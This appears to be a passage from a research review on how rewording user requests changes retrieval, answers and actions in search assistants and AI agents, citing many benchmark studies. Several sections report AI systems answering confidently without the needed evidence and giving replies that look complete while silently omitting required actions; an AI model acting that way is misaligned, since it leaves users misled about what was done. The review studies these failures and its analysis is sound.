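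Every kind of rewording reduced both retrieval quality and answer quality. The largest relative drop in Recall@5 was 40.41%, for informal queries on MS MARCO, a set of real Bing searches. The largest relative drop in answer match, the share of replies that contain a correct answer, was 38.86%, for queries with damaged grammar. Contriever's Recall@5 on the original MS MARCO queries was 0.25, so the 40.41% loss took it to about 0.15. ModernBERT's Recall@5 fell 15.55% on the same kind of test, from 0.40 to about 0.34. On average across all tests, Recall@5 fell 16.7% for Contriever and 13.3% for ModernBERT.

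The relevant passages mostly moved down the ranking rather than dropping out of it. With typing errors, Contriever's average loss was 22.2% for the top five passages but only 12.0% for the top 100. A pipeline that uses only the top five therefore misses evidence that is still available further down the ranking.

Changes in politeness reduced recall the least, by an average of 6.48%. Round-trip translation reduced it the most, by 19.56%, but it is also the least convincing test of wording alone. In one of the paper's examples, "Which company is HMS Blankney produced by?" came back as "What company is producing HMS Blankey?", which misspells the ship's name. A reader might still guess the right ship, but the name is the most useful part of the question for retrieval. The annotators who checked a sample of 250 rewrites allowed up to two changed characters in a name, and judged that 94.67% kept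 the original answer.

The scoring method also affects the size of the losses. Cao and colleagues scored one pipeline, ModernBERT with Qwen2.5-72B, both by answer match and with GPT-5 mini as a judge. The table gives the relative loss under each method for MS MARCO and for PopQA, a set of questions about people and things ranging from famous to obscure.

| Change to the query | PopQA, answer match | PopQA, judge | MS MARCO, answer match | MS MARCO, judge |
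|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder to read | 16.25% | 19.41% | 8.36% | 10.56% |
| Less formal | 10.68% | 11.79% | 20.72% | 4.05% |
| More polite | 7.36% | 6.75% | 16.62% | 1.75% |
| Typing errors | 19.27% | 21.20% | 8.22% | 5.32% |
| Translated there and back | 33.68% | 35.60% | 27.47% | 15.21% |

Answer match and the judge nearly agree on PopQA. On MS MARCO, the loss for informal queries is 20.72% by answer match and 4.05% by the judge. Answer match scored only about 0.2 on the original MS MARCO queries, probably because many correct answers there are phrases that a model can word differently. Informal questions may also prompt differently worded replies, which string matching counts as wrong. The PopQA losses are therefore safer to rely on.

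PopQA also gives the clearest comparison with models that retrieve nothing. Across all the rewordings, answer quality fell by 22.53% with retrieval and by 10.78% without it. When the queries were only made less formal, the models without retrieval did almost as well as before, so they could evidently still understand the question. The extra loss with retrieval must then come mostly from worse evidence. These figures measure how much each system lost when the wording changed, so they don't imply that people would get better answers by turning retrieval off.

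Larger generators reduced the loss for some kinds of rewording. For the harder-to-read PopQA questions, it fell from 22.35% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 16.25% with the 72-billion-parameter one. For translated questions, it stayed between 32% and 36% for all nine models. A larger generator can better interpret a clumsily worded question, but the passages don't contain the answer if the retriever has searched for the wrong subject.

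### Which component fails under which change

The fixed-document test measures how much inconsistency comes from the generator overall. Perçin and colleagues asked which component caused each kind of change. They tested four retrievers with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They changed the queries in five ways: padding, a more formal tone, vaguer phrasing, and typing errors in 10% or 25% of the words.

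They measured how each change affected the retriever alone, the generator with only correct documents, the generator with no documents, and the complete pipeline. They then correlated the complete pipeline's gains and losses on individual questions with those of each part. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together, and 0 that they were unrelated. The table shows the results for one pipeline, which combined the dense retriever BGE with Llama-3.1-8B.

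| Questions and component | Padding | Formal tone | Vaguer phrasing | Typos, 10% | Typos, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, retriever | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BioASQ, generator with correct documents | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Natural Questions, retriever | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Natural Questions, generator with correct documents | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

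On Natural Questions, answer quality tracked retrieval quality under every kind of change to the question. On the biomedical questions, it did so only for typing errors. When the researchers padded these questions or made them vaguer, BGE's recall changed little, but the pipeline's answers got considerably worse. The generator did badly on the same rewordings even when given only correct documents, so a better retriever would not have solved the problem.

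All the correlations are weak. The highest, 0.40, corresponds to 16% of the variation in the pipeline's results (0.40² = 0.16). The correlations are weak partly because the measures are coarse, since a small loss in recall may leave an answer intact and a correct answer can't become more correct. The table can help readers choose which component to examine first, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes to the variation.

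Even perfect retrieval would have left many errors. On the original BioASQ questions, before any rewording, Llama-3.1-8B gave a matching answer 61% of the time with the documents BGE retrieved and 71% of the time with only correct documents.

### An email assistant with newer models

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with more recent models. They used 400 questions from EnronQA, a dataset based on the emails of the energy company Enron. Each question has one email that contains the answer, and the system searches only the relevant user's inbox. The inboxes hold between 41 and 1,023 emails, with a median of 273.

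OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini rewrote every question in ten ways, two for each of five features of style. Six had a marked style (indirect, formal, casual, padded, emotional or ungrammatical), and four were plain controls (direct, concise, calm or grammatical). An indirect request hints at what the person wants, so "When is the budget meeting?" might become "I've lost track of when the budget meeting is." A rule-based program also produced versions with grammatical features of Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and Black South African English. It applied as many of these features as possible, so those versions are a deliberate worst case and don't represent how people typically write.

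The researchers then tried to rule out changes of meaning. A program rejected rewrites that lost a number. GPT-5.4 checked whether each rewrite asked for exactly the same information and showed the intended style. For most of the marked styles, it also checked whether a person could plausibly have typed the rewrite. Of the 4,000 style rewrites, 3,943 passed. Two researchers separately labelled 120 of them and agreed completely on whether the request had stayed the same.

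BM25, the learned-sparse retriever SPLADE and the dense retriever BGE-M3 each passed on five emails. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.4 mini and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 wrote the answers. With SPLADE and the original questions, GPT-5.6 Terra answered 92.8% of them correctly. The control rewrites changed this by no more than half a percentage point, which suggests that rewriting itself did little harm.

Padding had the largest effect, and nearly all of it came from BM25. The share of questions for which BM25 found the right email fell by 28 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy fell by 26. The effect grew with the amount of padding. The next table covers the 370 questions for which BM25 had found the right email using the original wording.

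| Length of the padded question, relative to the original | BM25 still finds the right email |
|---|---|
| 1.6 to 2.4 times | 95.7% |
| 2.4 to 2.9 times | 82.4% |
| 2.9 to 3.6 times | 57.0% |
| 3.6 to 16.5 times | 44.6% |

A small inbox may make this worse, because an everyday word in the padding can be rare among 273 emails, and BM25 gives rare words a high weight.

Padding the questions lowered the rate at which SPLADE found the right email by only about 0.2 points. Accuracy still fell by 3.0 points, so the padding also interfered slightly with reading. Anyone who tested only the BM25 pipeline would have seen a serious retrieval problem and probably missed the smaller reading problem.

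Indirect wording lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy by 3.2 points with SPLADE, while the share of correct emails retrieved fell by 1.8 points. Retrieval could explain up to about half of that loss. The dialect versions lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on average but retrieval by only 0.9, so at least two thirds of that loss came from reading. These effects are small, and the researchers ran each question only once per condition, so some individual changes may be random. But indirect wording lowered accuracy for all three models with all three retrievers, which would be unlikely by chance.

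The individual errors confirm that reading sometimes failed. Chen and colleagues examined every wrong answer that GPT-5.6 Terra gave to the original questions or their style rewrites when SPLADE had found the right email. In 44 cases, the model answered the original question correctly but a rewrite of it incorrectly. In 19 of these it stated something that the email didn't support. In four it gave the wrong kind of answer, such as a name when the question asked for a time, and in two it wrongly reported that the emails didn't contain the answer. Nine of the 44 were faults in the reference answer or the grading. The other 35 are less than 1% of the rewrites.

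Questions with several parts were more fragile here too. The marked styles turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 4.26% of cases for questions that needed at least three steps of reasoning and 4.08% for questions that asked two or more things at once, compared with 1.62% for simple questions. The answer to each question was in a single email, so the difference can't come from having to find several documents. Long or nested questions seem to be harder to read correctly after a rewording, as well as harder to find evidence for.

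A failed search was usually not obvious to the user. In 237 cases, GPT-5.6 Terra never received the right email. In 55 of them it reported that the information was missing, in 6 it hedged, and in the other 176 (74%) it answered confidently.

### Do the results hold for stronger models?

Most measurements come from open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. The email study is the closest to a replication on current systems. Its losses are far smaller than those of Cao and colleagues, but the newer models are only one possible reason. Finding one email among a few hundred is also much easier than finding a passage among millions, and the rewrites were checked more strictly. The model with the best baseline was not the most stable. With SPLADE, indirect wording lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for both GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 mini, and by a statistically insignificant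 1.5 points for Kimi K2.6.

Other tests of recent models show less about where the losses arise. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) tested a search assistant for geographic data with paraphrases written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A basic RAG pipeline had a Recall@10 of 37%, and a more elaborate one reached 70%. When they gave substantive answers, the two scored similarly for sticking to the retrieved evidence, at 71 and 74 out of 100. The paper attributes the remaining errors more to missing evidence and incomplete answers than to invention. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording also changes which brands commercial assistants with web search recommend, but its test doesn't separate the effects of searching from those of reading.

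Evidence from models without retrieval suggests that the reading problem shrinks as models become more capable but doesn't disappear. *Hallucination-R1* trains a model to write paraphrases that cause errors. More capable models made fewer mistakes on any single paraphrase, but for many questions they had answered correctly, at least one of five paraphrases still produced a wrong answer. Ordinary users would see lower error rates, because these paraphrases are designed to cause errors.

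None of these studies repeats the fixed-document comparison on a frontier model, so it is unclear whether retrieval's share of the inconsistency has grown as generators have improved. It could well have, since a better generator can make better use of the passages it gets but still can't use one that the retriever left out.

### Telling a retrieval failure from a reading failure

Retrieval is more likely to be the weak point when a rewording damages or dilutes the words that identify the subject. Padding a question with extra words hurts BM25 in this way, and misspelling a name hurts both BM25 and dense retrievers. The harm is greatest when few passages contain the answer and the model probably doesn't know it already, as with the obscure subjects in PopQA. A larger generator helps little in these cases.

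Reading is more likely than retrieval to be the weak point when the right passage is retrieved but the request is vague, indirect or complicated. Reading is also the main problem when a question has many acceptable answers, because small differences in wording can lead the model to select different points from the same documents. A better retriever would leave most of that variation in place.

When two wordings of a question get conflicting answers, a developer can check whether retrieval or the generator is responsible by giving each wording the documents retrieved for the other. If the answers switch, retrieval caused the conflict, and if each wording keeps its original answer, the generator did. If only one combination of wording and documents changes the answer, fixing either component might be enough.

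## What happens when the system decides what to search and do?

The pipelines in those tests searched once, usually with the user's question as the query. Many current assistants let the language model decide whether to search, write its own queries, read the results and search again. Some can also take actions, such as sending an email or changing a booking. Rewording a request can then change what the system does as well as which documents it finds.

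### Whether to search

Adaptive retrieval saves time on questions the model can answer from memory, and it avoids distracting the model with irrelevant documents. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* tested two designs, DRAGIN and Search-o1. As the model writes, DRAGIN computes a score from token probabilities and attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier word. It searches when the score passes a threshold. In Search-o1, the model itself decides when to search, without a threshold. It writes a query, receives the results and continues writing.

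With a threshold, as with the cut-off in a ranking, a tiny change in a score can reverse a yes-or-no decision. The study set DRAGIN's threshold at 0.6, so a wording that scores 0.61 triggers a search and one that scores 0.59 doesn't.

The researchers took 500 questions from each of six sets, three with single-fact questions, such as SQuAD, and three with multi-step ones, such as 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each question had six machine-made variants: informal, hard to read, phrased as a statement, phrased as a command, misspelt and ungrammatical. Volunteers also wrote two versions of each of 100 questions per set. The main models were Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, and Llama-3.1-8B from 2024. A smaller check used GPT-4o mini, also from 2024. All three are well behind current models.

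For up to 55% of questions, the volunteers' rewrites changed whether QwQ-32B decided to search. A question counted if either of its two rewrites changed the decision, so the rate for a single rewrite was lower, between 27.5% and 55%. With 100 questions per set, the 55% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Randomness in the model's output doesn't seem to explain much of the change, since on SQuAD the decision changed for 45% of questions both at temperature 0 and at the study's usual 0.7.

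A changed decision about whether to search does no harm if the model can answer correctly without searching. Harm occurs when the model needs to search but doesn't, which happened for up to 9.4% of misspelt questions.

Accuracy also fell. With Search-o1 and BM25, QwQ-32B correctly answered 63.4% of the original 2WikiMultiHopQA questions but only 50.6% of the misspelt ones. The misspellings were severe. For example, one question became "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri". But the volunteers' versions also greatly reduced accuracy, even when the dense retriever Contriever replaced BM25. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA with Contriever.

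| Model and design | Original | Misspelt | Volunteers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DRAGIN | 37.6 | 23.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Search-o1 | 20.2 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| QwQ-32B, DRAGIN | 26.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| QwQ-32B, Search-o1 | 59.2 | 45.8 | 43.4 |

The paper concludes that larger models are more accurate but not correspondingly more robust, though the finding on robustness depends on the measure. With Search-o1, misspelling lowered accuracy by 13.4 points for QwQ-32B and 10.4 for Llama, but Llama lost half of its correct answers and QwQ-32B less than a quarter. With Search-o1 and BM25, QwQ-32B's answers on this set were also more alike across wordings than Llama's. But its number of searches varied more, changing by 78 to 88% on average after a machine-made rewording, compared with 40 to 54% for Llama. Some of that variation would probably occur on reruns with the same wording,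 and the study gives no baseline for it. The two models also differ in family and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

Newer models differ widely in how often they search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, xAI's Grok-4.3 on 766 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The developer's instructions also affect how often a model searches. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those written for GPT-5.3-chat.

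Amani and colleagues didn't reword the prompts, but their figures imply an upper limit on how often rewording could change the decision to search. If GPT-5.3-chat searches for 14% of prompts in each of two wordings, its decisions can differ on at most 28% of them. On the same assumption, the limit is 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which skipped the search for 17.5% of prompts.

How much a changed search decision affects accuracy also depends on the model. Amani and colleagues took the prompts for which each model had searched and reran them with search turned off. GPT-5.3-chat's average rating for factual accuracy fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5, while Claude's rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41. A language model gave these ratings, and human ratings were within one point of them only 67 to 77% of the time.

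### What to search for

A model that writes its own queries can remove differences in wording between users' questions. One person might type "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea", while another writes three sentences about a prescription, a bad night and feeling queasy. If the model turns both into "antibiotics nausea relief", the search engine returns the same documents.

Amani and colleagues studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that the assistants shortened requests a lot. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all of the resulting search queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Shortening removes padding of the kind that hurt BM25 in the email tests. But two people who type the same question can still trigger different searches, because the model also draws on the rest of the conversation. About 80% of the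 words in an assistant's first queries appeared in the earlier conversation and 30% in the latest prompt (some appeared in both).

Differences can also grow from one search to the next, because each new query depends partly on what the last one found. *How You Ask Matters!* traces QwQ-32B's searches for the earlier example, in which a volunteer garbled a question about the directors of two films into one about a person. The films were *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* and *Harvest: 3,000 Years*. The table describes what each query looked for, and the last column gives the similarity between the two queries at each step, where 1 means identical.

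| Search | From the original question | From the volunteer's version | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who directed *Priscilla* | The same query without its comma | 0.99 |
| 2 | Who directed *Harvest* | An identical query | 1.00 |
| 3 | When the director of *Harvest* was born | Who directed *Harvest*, again | 0.85 |
| 4 | When Giuliano Carnimeo was born | Who directed a Korean film with the title of *Harvest* | 0.13 |

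The first two searches corrected almost all of the garbled wording. By the fourth, the model was looking for an Italian director in one run and a Korean film in the other. Both were wrong, since *Harvest: 3,000 Years* is an Ethiopian film by Haile Gerima, but the benchmark counts the fourth search in the run with the original wording as a success.

Across the volunteers' rewrites, queries that drifted further from the query for the original question tended to retrieve different documents, with a correlation of −0.75 between query similarity and document divergence. This is largely expected, since different queries normally return different results. The link between drift and missing the relevant documents was weaker (−0.35), and the link between missing them and losing accuracy was weaker still (−0.20). Drift is therefore a plausible cause of wrong answers in these tests, but it explains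 only a small part of the variation.

Whether an agent recovers from a bad start depends partly on whether it later broadens its search or reconsiders its direction. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 14 million search requests from agents and found that they mostly narrowed their queries or moved to a neighbouring aspect of the subject. Fewer than 11% of their moves broadened the search. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure in which research agents, often faced with several plausible directions early on, follow one before gathering enough evidence to compare them. If the user's wording influences that early choice, the agent may never revisit it, though this is an inference because neither study varied the wording.

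### Recommendations

Many questions people ask search assistants have no single right answer. In May 2026, Jack and colleagues tested how rewording affects product recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search. They took about 20 requests, such as "best CRM", wrote about five variants of each, and ran every wording 20 times in each of three set-ups. To measure how much the recommendations change when the wording stays the same, they ran 50 other prompts 30 times each in four set-ups. Each half of the study had about 6,000 runs.

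Two language models extracted the recommended brands from each answer, and a brand counted only if both found it. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between two lists. The last two columns use the earlier formula, 2J/(1 + J), to convert this overlap into the share of a list that stays or changes.

| Comparison | Jaccard overlap | Brands in common | Brands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, run again | 0.50 to 0.61 | 67 to 76% | 24 to 33% |
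| Same prompt, other company's model | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| Cosmetic rewording | 0.288 | 45% | 55% |
| Added or changed constraint | 0.135 | 24% | 76% |

The paper reports a turnover of 33 to 38% for reruns, but these figures don't match its own formula, which gives 24% rather than 38% for an overlap of 0.61. Correcting them widens the gap between rewording and rerunning, so that a cosmetic rewording replaced 22 to 31 percentage points more of the list than a rerun did. These conversions are approximate because they are calculated from averages.

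A buyer who asks for the "top CRM" instead of the "best CRM" might therefore see more than half of the brands listed change, but about a quarter to a third of the brands would have changed anyway. Setting the models to reason for longer made little difference to either figure.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the baseline used different prompts from the paraphrased requests. If those prompts produce more consistent answers even when the wording stays the same, the comparison exaggerates the effect of wording. Jack and colleagues ran each paraphrase 20 times, so their data could provide a matched baseline, but their published comparison uses the separate prompts.

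Some rewordings in the cosmetic group also change the request. "Compare top CRMs" calls for several products, while "recommend a CRM" could reasonably get one. A difference in length alone lowers the overlap. If one answer names three brands and another names the same three plus three more, the Jaccard overlap is 0.5 even though the answers don't conflict. In the constraint group, different lists are often correct, so an overlap of 0.135 there is not evidence of a fault.

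The researchers also have a commercial interest. They work for Unusual, a company that works on how AI assistants present brands, and the paper argues that tools which track a brand's visibility with a fixed set of prompts are unreliable. The direction of the result is still credible, because the 95% confidence interval for cosmetic rewordings is 0.215 to 0.361, well below even the least stable rerun figure of 0.50. An independent test with matched prompts would give a better estimate of the gap.

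### Research reports

Deep research agents run many searches and write long reports with citations, so they have far more opportunities to diverge. Their reports can differ even when the prompt stays the same. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave one commercial agent the same prompt ten times. The median Jaccard overlap between two reports was about 0.12 for the organisations and other entities they named, and just over 0.01 for the web pages they cited. For two reports that cite the same number of pages, the second figure means they shared roughly one cited page in fifty.

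A paraphrase test on that agent could hardly detect any effect on its sources, because the overlap was already close to zero. This comes from one study of one agent, though, and the overlap varied a lot with the kind of entity.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, compared complete research questions with versions that lacked a restriction such as a time or place, replaced technical terms with everyday ones, or dropped preferences about the answer. For instance, they changed "NSAIDs", a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, to "pain relievers". These versions are broader than the originals, so the losses the study found reflect missing information and are not direct evidence about pure paraphrase.

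How people phrase requests still matters when the system decides what to search and do. Wen and colleagues logged three junior researchers' conversations with a research agent for two weeks and found 203 cases in which someone reworded a query after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first.

The three agents were DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. With vaguer questions, their searches ranged more widely and contained fewer of the user's words. More of the search terms appeared nowhere in the question, earlier queries or retrieved documents, so they presumably came from the model's training. The reports covered less of what the complete question asked for, especially when the vaguer version left out a restriction or technical term. The share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly,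 so a report could be well sourced and still answer the wrong question.

The agents usually continued without mentioning that anything was missing, and they rarely asked the user. Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports without one. One likely reason is that agents most easily notice the largest gaps, which are also the hardest to fill with a guess.

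### Actions

An agent that acts can leave part of the work undone, a kind of failure that a question-answering system can't have. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of such agents. It covered 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two kinds of task: general assistance that requires web browsing and files, and airline customer service that involves changing bookings. The researchers ran each original task five times and also tested five paraphrases of it, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

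The paraphrase score is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Scores varied widely between models, and the newest ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, generally showed modest improvements. The agents coped well with simulated technical faults such as timeouts, and some handled a broken tool more reliably than a reworded instruction. Even when the instructions stayed the same, agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, despite running at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

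The average score probably understates the effect of wording, because gains on some tasks cancel out losses on others. Some paraphrases may also be easier than the original questions. For example, one original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample paraphrase, "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right? whats the population of paris", already gives the country and the capital.

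The email study by Chen and colleagues shows which part of the work goes wrong. Besides running the question-answering test, the researchers gave agents reworded requests from two benchmarks. ToolTalk has 50 conversations of about four user turns each, and an agent succeeds only if it makes every required tool call and takes no incorrect action. The researchers also used 90 email tasks from WorkBench, where an agent succeeds only if the mailbox and other records end up in the correct state. They ran every condition three times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of chance.

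With the original requests, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 52.7% of ToolTalk conversations and 90.7% of WorkBench tasks. The table gives the change in percentage points for three styles of rewording.

| Measure | Indirect | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolTalk, success | −22.4 | −13.9 | −4.0 |
| ToolTalk, required calls made | −11.3 | −10.3 | −2.6 |
| ToolTalk, incorrect actions | +3.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
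| WorkBench, success | −10.7 | −12.2 | −0.4 |
| WorkBench, no tool call at all | +1.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 |
| WorkBench, unwanted changes | −2.6 | −4.1 | −0.4 |

The agent did less of the required work when requests were indirect or formal, but its wrong actions did not rise significantly. With formal requests on WorkBench, the share of tasks in which the agent called no tool rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, which is nearly enough to account for the whole drop in performance. Formal wording made almost no difference when the same model only had to answer questions.

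Indirect requests on WorkBench failed differently. The agent usually acted, but its calls matched the required ones less closely. However, how closely calls match is a poor guide to success, because the match fell even further when requests were phrased casually, yet casual phrasing hardly affected success.

Chen and colleagues suggest that these styles hide the instruction. "Delete Anna's email" puts the action first. A formal version might begin "I should be grateful if you would delete", which moves the verb into a subordinate clause, and an indirect one might only say that the inbox is getting cluttered. But this can't be the full explanation, because padded requests on WorkBench kept the original verb in the main clause about as rarely as formal ones (14.4% vs. 15.5%), yet padding lowered success by only 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

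An agent that doesn't act on a hint may also be behaving sensibly. Someone who complains about a cluttered inbox may not want anything deleted, and deleting the wrong email could be worse than doing nothing. Failing to act on a formal request is harder to justify, because the request states what the person wants.

The exact losses are uncertain. With only 50 conversations, the 95% interval for the loss on indirect requests in ToolTalk is 10.9 to 35.4 points. Plain, concise rewrites, which were supposed to be harmless, also lost 9.0 points there, so some of the loss may come from rewriting in general. On WorkBench, only 64 of the 90 indirect rewrites passed the checks. The others often failed because they had lost the detail that identified the right record. The detailed results still list 90 tasks for that condition, so it is unclear whether the failed rewrites were left out.

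Other models had similar drops on ToolTalk. Indirect requests lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 19.7 points and Kimi K2.6's by 14.3. Formal requests lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 16.7 points, but Kimi's drop of 3.5 points was not statistically significant.

Users can easily miss an omitted action because the reply may look complete. Suppose someone asks an assistant to move a meeting to three o'clock and tell the other participants. The assistant changes the calendar and replies, "Your meeting is now at three," but never emails the participants. The reply is true, so the user has no reason to suspect a problem until nobody turns up. Checking the reply for errors wouldn't reveal the omission, and neither would counting harmful actions. On WorkBench, formal requests reduced unwanted changes from 8.9% to 4.8% of tasks, so a developer who monitored only unwanted changes would have seen an improvement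 even though the agent was finishing less of the work.

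## Do people who write differently get different evidence?

A child, a doctor and someone who learned English as an adult each have their own habitual way of phrasing a question. If a retriever handles one group's wording badly, people in that group will keep getting poor evidence.

Evidence can also differ without being worse. Someone in Germany who asks about tax needs German rules, so *XRAG* (2025), a study of retrieval across languages, counts search results for such a question as sufficient only if they refer to those rules. Background can matter in medicine too, because conditions such as sickle cell disease are more common in some populations than in others. Evidence is worse when it is less likely to answer the person's question. To detect that, researchers need to know which documents contain the answer, because they can't tell whether anyone got worse evidence just by counting how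 many documents changed.

### What people type

Alaofi and colleagues reviewed research on how age, knowledge, language and device affect searching. Queries typed on a phone tend to be short, while spoken ones are longer and closer to ordinary speech. Experts write longer queries than novices and use more technical terms. In 2015 Monchaux and colleagues found that psychology experts were better than novices at finding correct answers, mainly because they kept reformulating their queries with terms from the field. Chinese speakers who searched in English had trouble with specialised terms and chose simpler keywords, and Hungarian speakers also preferred short queries.

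Children misspell more words and tend to type whole questions, which work less well than adults' queries. Older adults take more of their words from the task description and add fewer of their own. According to *The Age-related Differences in Web Information Search Process* (2020), they also enter fewer queries, with fewer keywords in each, and these often miss the relevant information. When a search fails, older adults are less likely than younger people to add or remove words.

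Most of these studies observed people using ordinary search engines. The same habits may carry over only partly to chat assistants, where people write much longer requests.

### Simulated users

Query logs rarely show who typed each query, so Alaofi and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate different users. They started with 129 questions from two test collections, dated 2021 and 2022, and wrote 18 profiles. Six profiles described invented people, such as Emily the scientist and Noah the curious child, eight described groups that share one trait, and four described changes to the text, such as misspelling. GPT-4 wrote three versions of every question for each profile and three more without a profile, for a total of 7,353 queries.

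Pairs of native English speakers then checked a 10% sample. A query passed the meaning check only if both annotators thought it meant the same as the original. They also judged whether each query was more likely to come from the intended group or the opposite one. The table gives the results for the eight groups, and the last column compares their nDCG@10 scores with those of the original questions in the 2022 collection.

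| Simulated group | Same meaning | Fits the group | Search results compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 67% | 74% | Worse |
| Senior | 82% | 85% | Better |
| Non-native speaker | 92% | 62% | Worse |
| Native speaker | 84% | 84% | Better |
| Novice | 84% | 70% | Worse |
| Expert | 72% | 79% | Better |
| Mobile user | 92% | 95% | Better |
| Voice user | 97% | 100% | About the same |

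The check on fit was lenient because a query also passed if the annotators thought both groups were equally likely to have written it. The 2021 collection is less useful for this comparison. Most systems did best there with the original questions, probably because the collection includes passages that Bing had returned for those questions.

A third of the child queries failed the check on meaning, which could explain some of their poor results. Noah's queries are better evidence that wording matters, because 92% of them kept the meaning and they still did significantly worse than the originals. The child queries did even worse, most likely because the child profile also specified misspellings. Changes of meaning are also unlikely to explain the non-native speakers' losses, since their queries passed the check more often than the native speakers' did.

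The expert advantage may be partly artificial. Ma and colleagues found that models writing as experts often use terms that a searcher would learn only from the results. The senior profile is also doubtful, because the queries GPT-4 wrote as a senior were better than the originals, whereas real older adults' queries often fail.

*Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017) found clear differences between age and gender groups in how people used Bing and in the standard measures of its performance. Most of these differences shrank greatly after the researchers controlled for the context of each search. Men and women were then equally satisfied, and older users were slightly more satisfied than younger ones. Satisfaction doesn't prove that people found the right documents, but the audit shows that groups can appear to get different service because they use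 the system for different things.

Alaofi and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the passages by the same standard of relevance regardless of who was asking. A simple passage that suits a child could therefore get a low grade, so some of the child's lower score may reflect different evidence rather than worse evidence.

### Why changing systems didn't help

The researchers ran the queries through 15 search systems. Nine were lexical, four were neural rerankers, one used a model to add likely queries to the documents, and one, ANCE, was a dense retriever. They then used an analysis of variance to test whether some systems performed better than others for particular profiles.

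If a child's wording lowers every system's nDCG@10 by 0.15, the profile matters a lot but doesn't interact with the system. If the same wording lowers one system's score by 0.05 and another's by 0.25, profile and system do interact, and a child would do well to choose the first system. Alaofi and colleagues measured these effects with partial omega-squared, which is similar to partial eta-squared but corrects for chance. The interaction between system and profile was only 0.010 in the 2021 collection and 0.016 in the 2022 one. All the other effects, including that of the profile, were above 0.2, and the researchers count 0.14 or more as large.

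The systems therefore had largely the same weaknesses. The scientist's antibiotics query, which failed with BM25 and did well with ANCE, was not typical. Switching from a weak system to a strong one would usually improve results for both children and adults but leave much of the gap between them. The order of the systems changed between profiles, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.69 to 0.77 (1 means the same order), but mostly among systems with similar scores. A system was almost never significantly better than another for one profile and significantly worse than it for a different profile.

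This result may depend on the choice of systems. Of the 15 tested, most relied on matching words, and only one was a dense retriever. Alaofi and colleagues also point out that none was designed to cope with varied wordings, so a system built for that purpose might narrow the gap. The effect of the profile also depended strongly on the subject of the question, so a group that does badly on average can still do well on some subjects.

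### Medical questions in African American Language

In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested newer retrievers on dialect. They compared questions in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with questions in what they call White Mainstream English (WME). The questions came from a website where patients describe a problem and a doctor replies. For each question, the retriever searched all 112,165 replies, and the researchers checked how high it ranked the doctor's reply to that patient.

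This comes close to measuring whether the evidence is worse, because there is a known right answer. But it doesn't account for replies to other patients that might be just as useful.

The researchers used two sets of questions. For the paired set, a program rewrote each of 4,999 WME questions three times with features of AAL, intended to keep the content the same. The natural set had questions from real patients, 647 of which a classifier had labelled as AAL and 659 as WME. The table shows how much lower the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was for AAL in each set. The last column shows how much MRR rose when GPT-5 mini translated the 647 natural AAL questions into WME before the search.

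| Retriever | Gap, paired set | Gap, natural set | Gain from translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 (not significant) | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 (not significant) |
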